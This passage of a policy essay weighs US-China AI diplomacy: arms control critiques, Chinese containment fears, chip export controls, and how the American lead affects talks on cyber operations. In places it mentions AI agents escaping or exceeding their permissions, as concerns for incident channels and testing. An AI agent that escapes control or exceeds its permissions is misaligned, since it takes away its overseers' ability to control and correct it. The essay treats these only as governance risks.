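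The meeting looks less one-sided in the governments' own summaries. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reports that Beijing objected to American "restrictions and pressure" and that the United States complained about China's "misuse of AI". Six months later the presidents endorsed the principle on nuclear weapons, which would be surprising if Beijing had wanted only chips from the talks.

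Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is doubtful for another reason. He told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. According to VOA, he thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. But he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

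In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject agreements altogether. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that Beijing intends to cheat. In their view, a treaty would slow only the Americans, because US courts and officials would make companies obey it while the Chinese Communist Party could quietly excuse Chinese companies. They add that China is behind, so it would benefit from any rule that slowed the leader.

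They add that inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a deceptive email campaign. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's violations of arms control treaties as precedents. In both cases, they argue, knowing about the violations was not enough to stop them.

This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits how capable AI models may become, but a weaker one against a promise about what militaries may do. Such a promise would not slow OpenAI or Anthropic. American courts would probably have little part in enforcing it, because cyber operations are secret, and Washington could cheat too. China's record after 2015 gives Americans reason to expect violations, although the hacking did become less frequent for several years.

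Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China access to chips, manufacturing equipment and skilled people. They cite estimates that these advantages have a half-life of five to ten years. Yet they describe weak enforcement, including an alleged scheme in Singapore to hide the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that tried to use such chips through cloud services. Tighter controls might slow China's next model, but they would not remove any hackers already inside American networks.

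### Would American proposals keep China behind?

Chinese critics suspect the United States wants limits because it is ahead. Before the September talks, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In July, Xi said AI must always remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

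The director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University makes the fullest case in Global Times. If Washington regards any narrowing of its lead as a threat, the director argues, it could use the language of arms control to write the existing gap into international rules. China would then build up its own technology to protect itself, and Washington would treat that as a new threat and add more restrictions. In mid-October, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from their systems.

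American conduct supports some of this suspicion. Washington restricts the chips China needs to train better models, and by early June the NSA was reportedly preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations. Khalid thinks it is unrealistic to ask China to give up capabilities that the United States is already putting to use. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

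But the objection applies mainly to limits on building better models. China could warn the United States about an escaped agent, or promise not to attack hospitals, and still catch up. The Fudan director's own suggestions are incident reporting, tests for agents that exceed their permissions, emergency channels and human control over critical systems. None of these would require either country to stop building better models, and the article does not propose limits on military hacking.

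Critics in each country accuse the other country of using safety concerns to slow its rival. Both groups might be right about some proposals, which is a good reason to start with promises about conduct.

Beijing has shown more signs of taking the dangers seriously since 2024. Center points to Chinese researchers' worries, more open statements by the leadership, and the confidence China has gained from having several capable models. The Korea Times cites mixed figures from the research group Concordia AI. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results with any release in the past year.

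Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. She also suggests in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that after a major incident, China might close itself off, as it did with COVID-19, instead of sharing what happened. If so, Beijing could sincerely fear runaway agents and still be a poor partner in an incident channel.

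### Are chips still worth bargaining over?

Beijing wanted relief from export controls in 2024, but Washington refused to trade chips for safety commitments, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recalls.

By May 2026, Chinese interest in such a trade seemed to have faded. Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Khalid writes that Beijing told customs officers to keep the chips out and told Chinese companies to delay their orders. CSIS found no reports of shipments by the time of the summit.

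US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at that summit. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) took this as a sign that relief from the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) likewise pointed to China's push for self-sufficiency.

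However, Beijing reportedly hoped to reopen the question in September, and the heads of Chinese laboratories have complained that they lack computing power. China may want better chips than the H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced. If so, Washington would have little to trade, because Beijing does not want the chips it can have, and selling it the best ones would shrink the lead that American officials are trying to protect.

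The essay *Before parity* in China Books Review suggests a different incentive for Chinese restraint. The United States could let selected Chinese companies have their software tested with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with limited use of the model. The companies could then repair their systems without getting a hacking tool. But a Chinese bank, for example, would have to show its code to a company whose engineers had reportedly helped the NSA, so Beijing would probably refuse.

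Trade can also weaken Washington's bargaining position. According to CSIS, the administration paused its plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon in December 2025 because officials feared that sanctions would damage that autumn's trade deal. The threat of sanctions had helped produce the 2015 agreement on trade secrets. Beijing has less reason to make or keep a promise about hacking if it expects Washington to put trade first.

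### Does the American lead help?

Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

The China Books Review essay takes nearly the opposite view on serious negotiations. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, it argues that credible talks on governing and controlling these models must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. It still advises Washington to use its lead now to establish some norms. It also warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has for sabotage, so a larger American lead would not necessarily be safer.

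Estimates of the US lead in AI vary. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reports that two weeks after the summit, Bessent said China was "trailing substantially". Ferren and colleagues say the United States leads "only by months". Center put Chinese companies only a few months behind American ones, according to WVIA. The essay in China Books Review cites a longer estimate for hacking from Anthropic's founder, who thought rivals would need six to twelve months to match Mythos.

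The real gap may be wider or narrower for cyber operations than for AI in general. Laboratories and governments do not release some of their systems, and a developer may weaken a model's hacking ability before releasing it. A military could also gain more from a slightly older model without safeguards than from a better one that refuses its requests.

The gap between models is also a poor guide to which country could do more damage. Hackers who already have the password to a power company's controls may not need the best model. They can also use the other country's models, as the Chinese group did when it ran its 2025 campaign on Claude. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) therefore argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, whether or not American ones are better. He finds that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

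Experience so far suggests that modest agreements do not require parity. The United States was ahead when the two countries endorsed the nuclear principle in 2024 and agreed on the incident channel in 2026. The Cold War offers some support for both views. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, but they agreed to limit their missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

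McGuire's point helps explain why limits on AI itself are so hard to agree on now. If Beijing expects to close the gap within a year, it has good reason to wait for a better deal. Washington has little reason to accept limits on its own models while it thinks it can stay ahead.

A no-cyber-war pledge depends more on the access each country has to the other's networks. The two may already have roughly equal access, as Trump's remark implied, or China may have more, as Ferren and colleagues fear. So negotiators would not have to wait for China to build a model as capable as Mythos. But even a model as good as America's best would not give Beijing a reason to abandon hidden access it hopes will keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.
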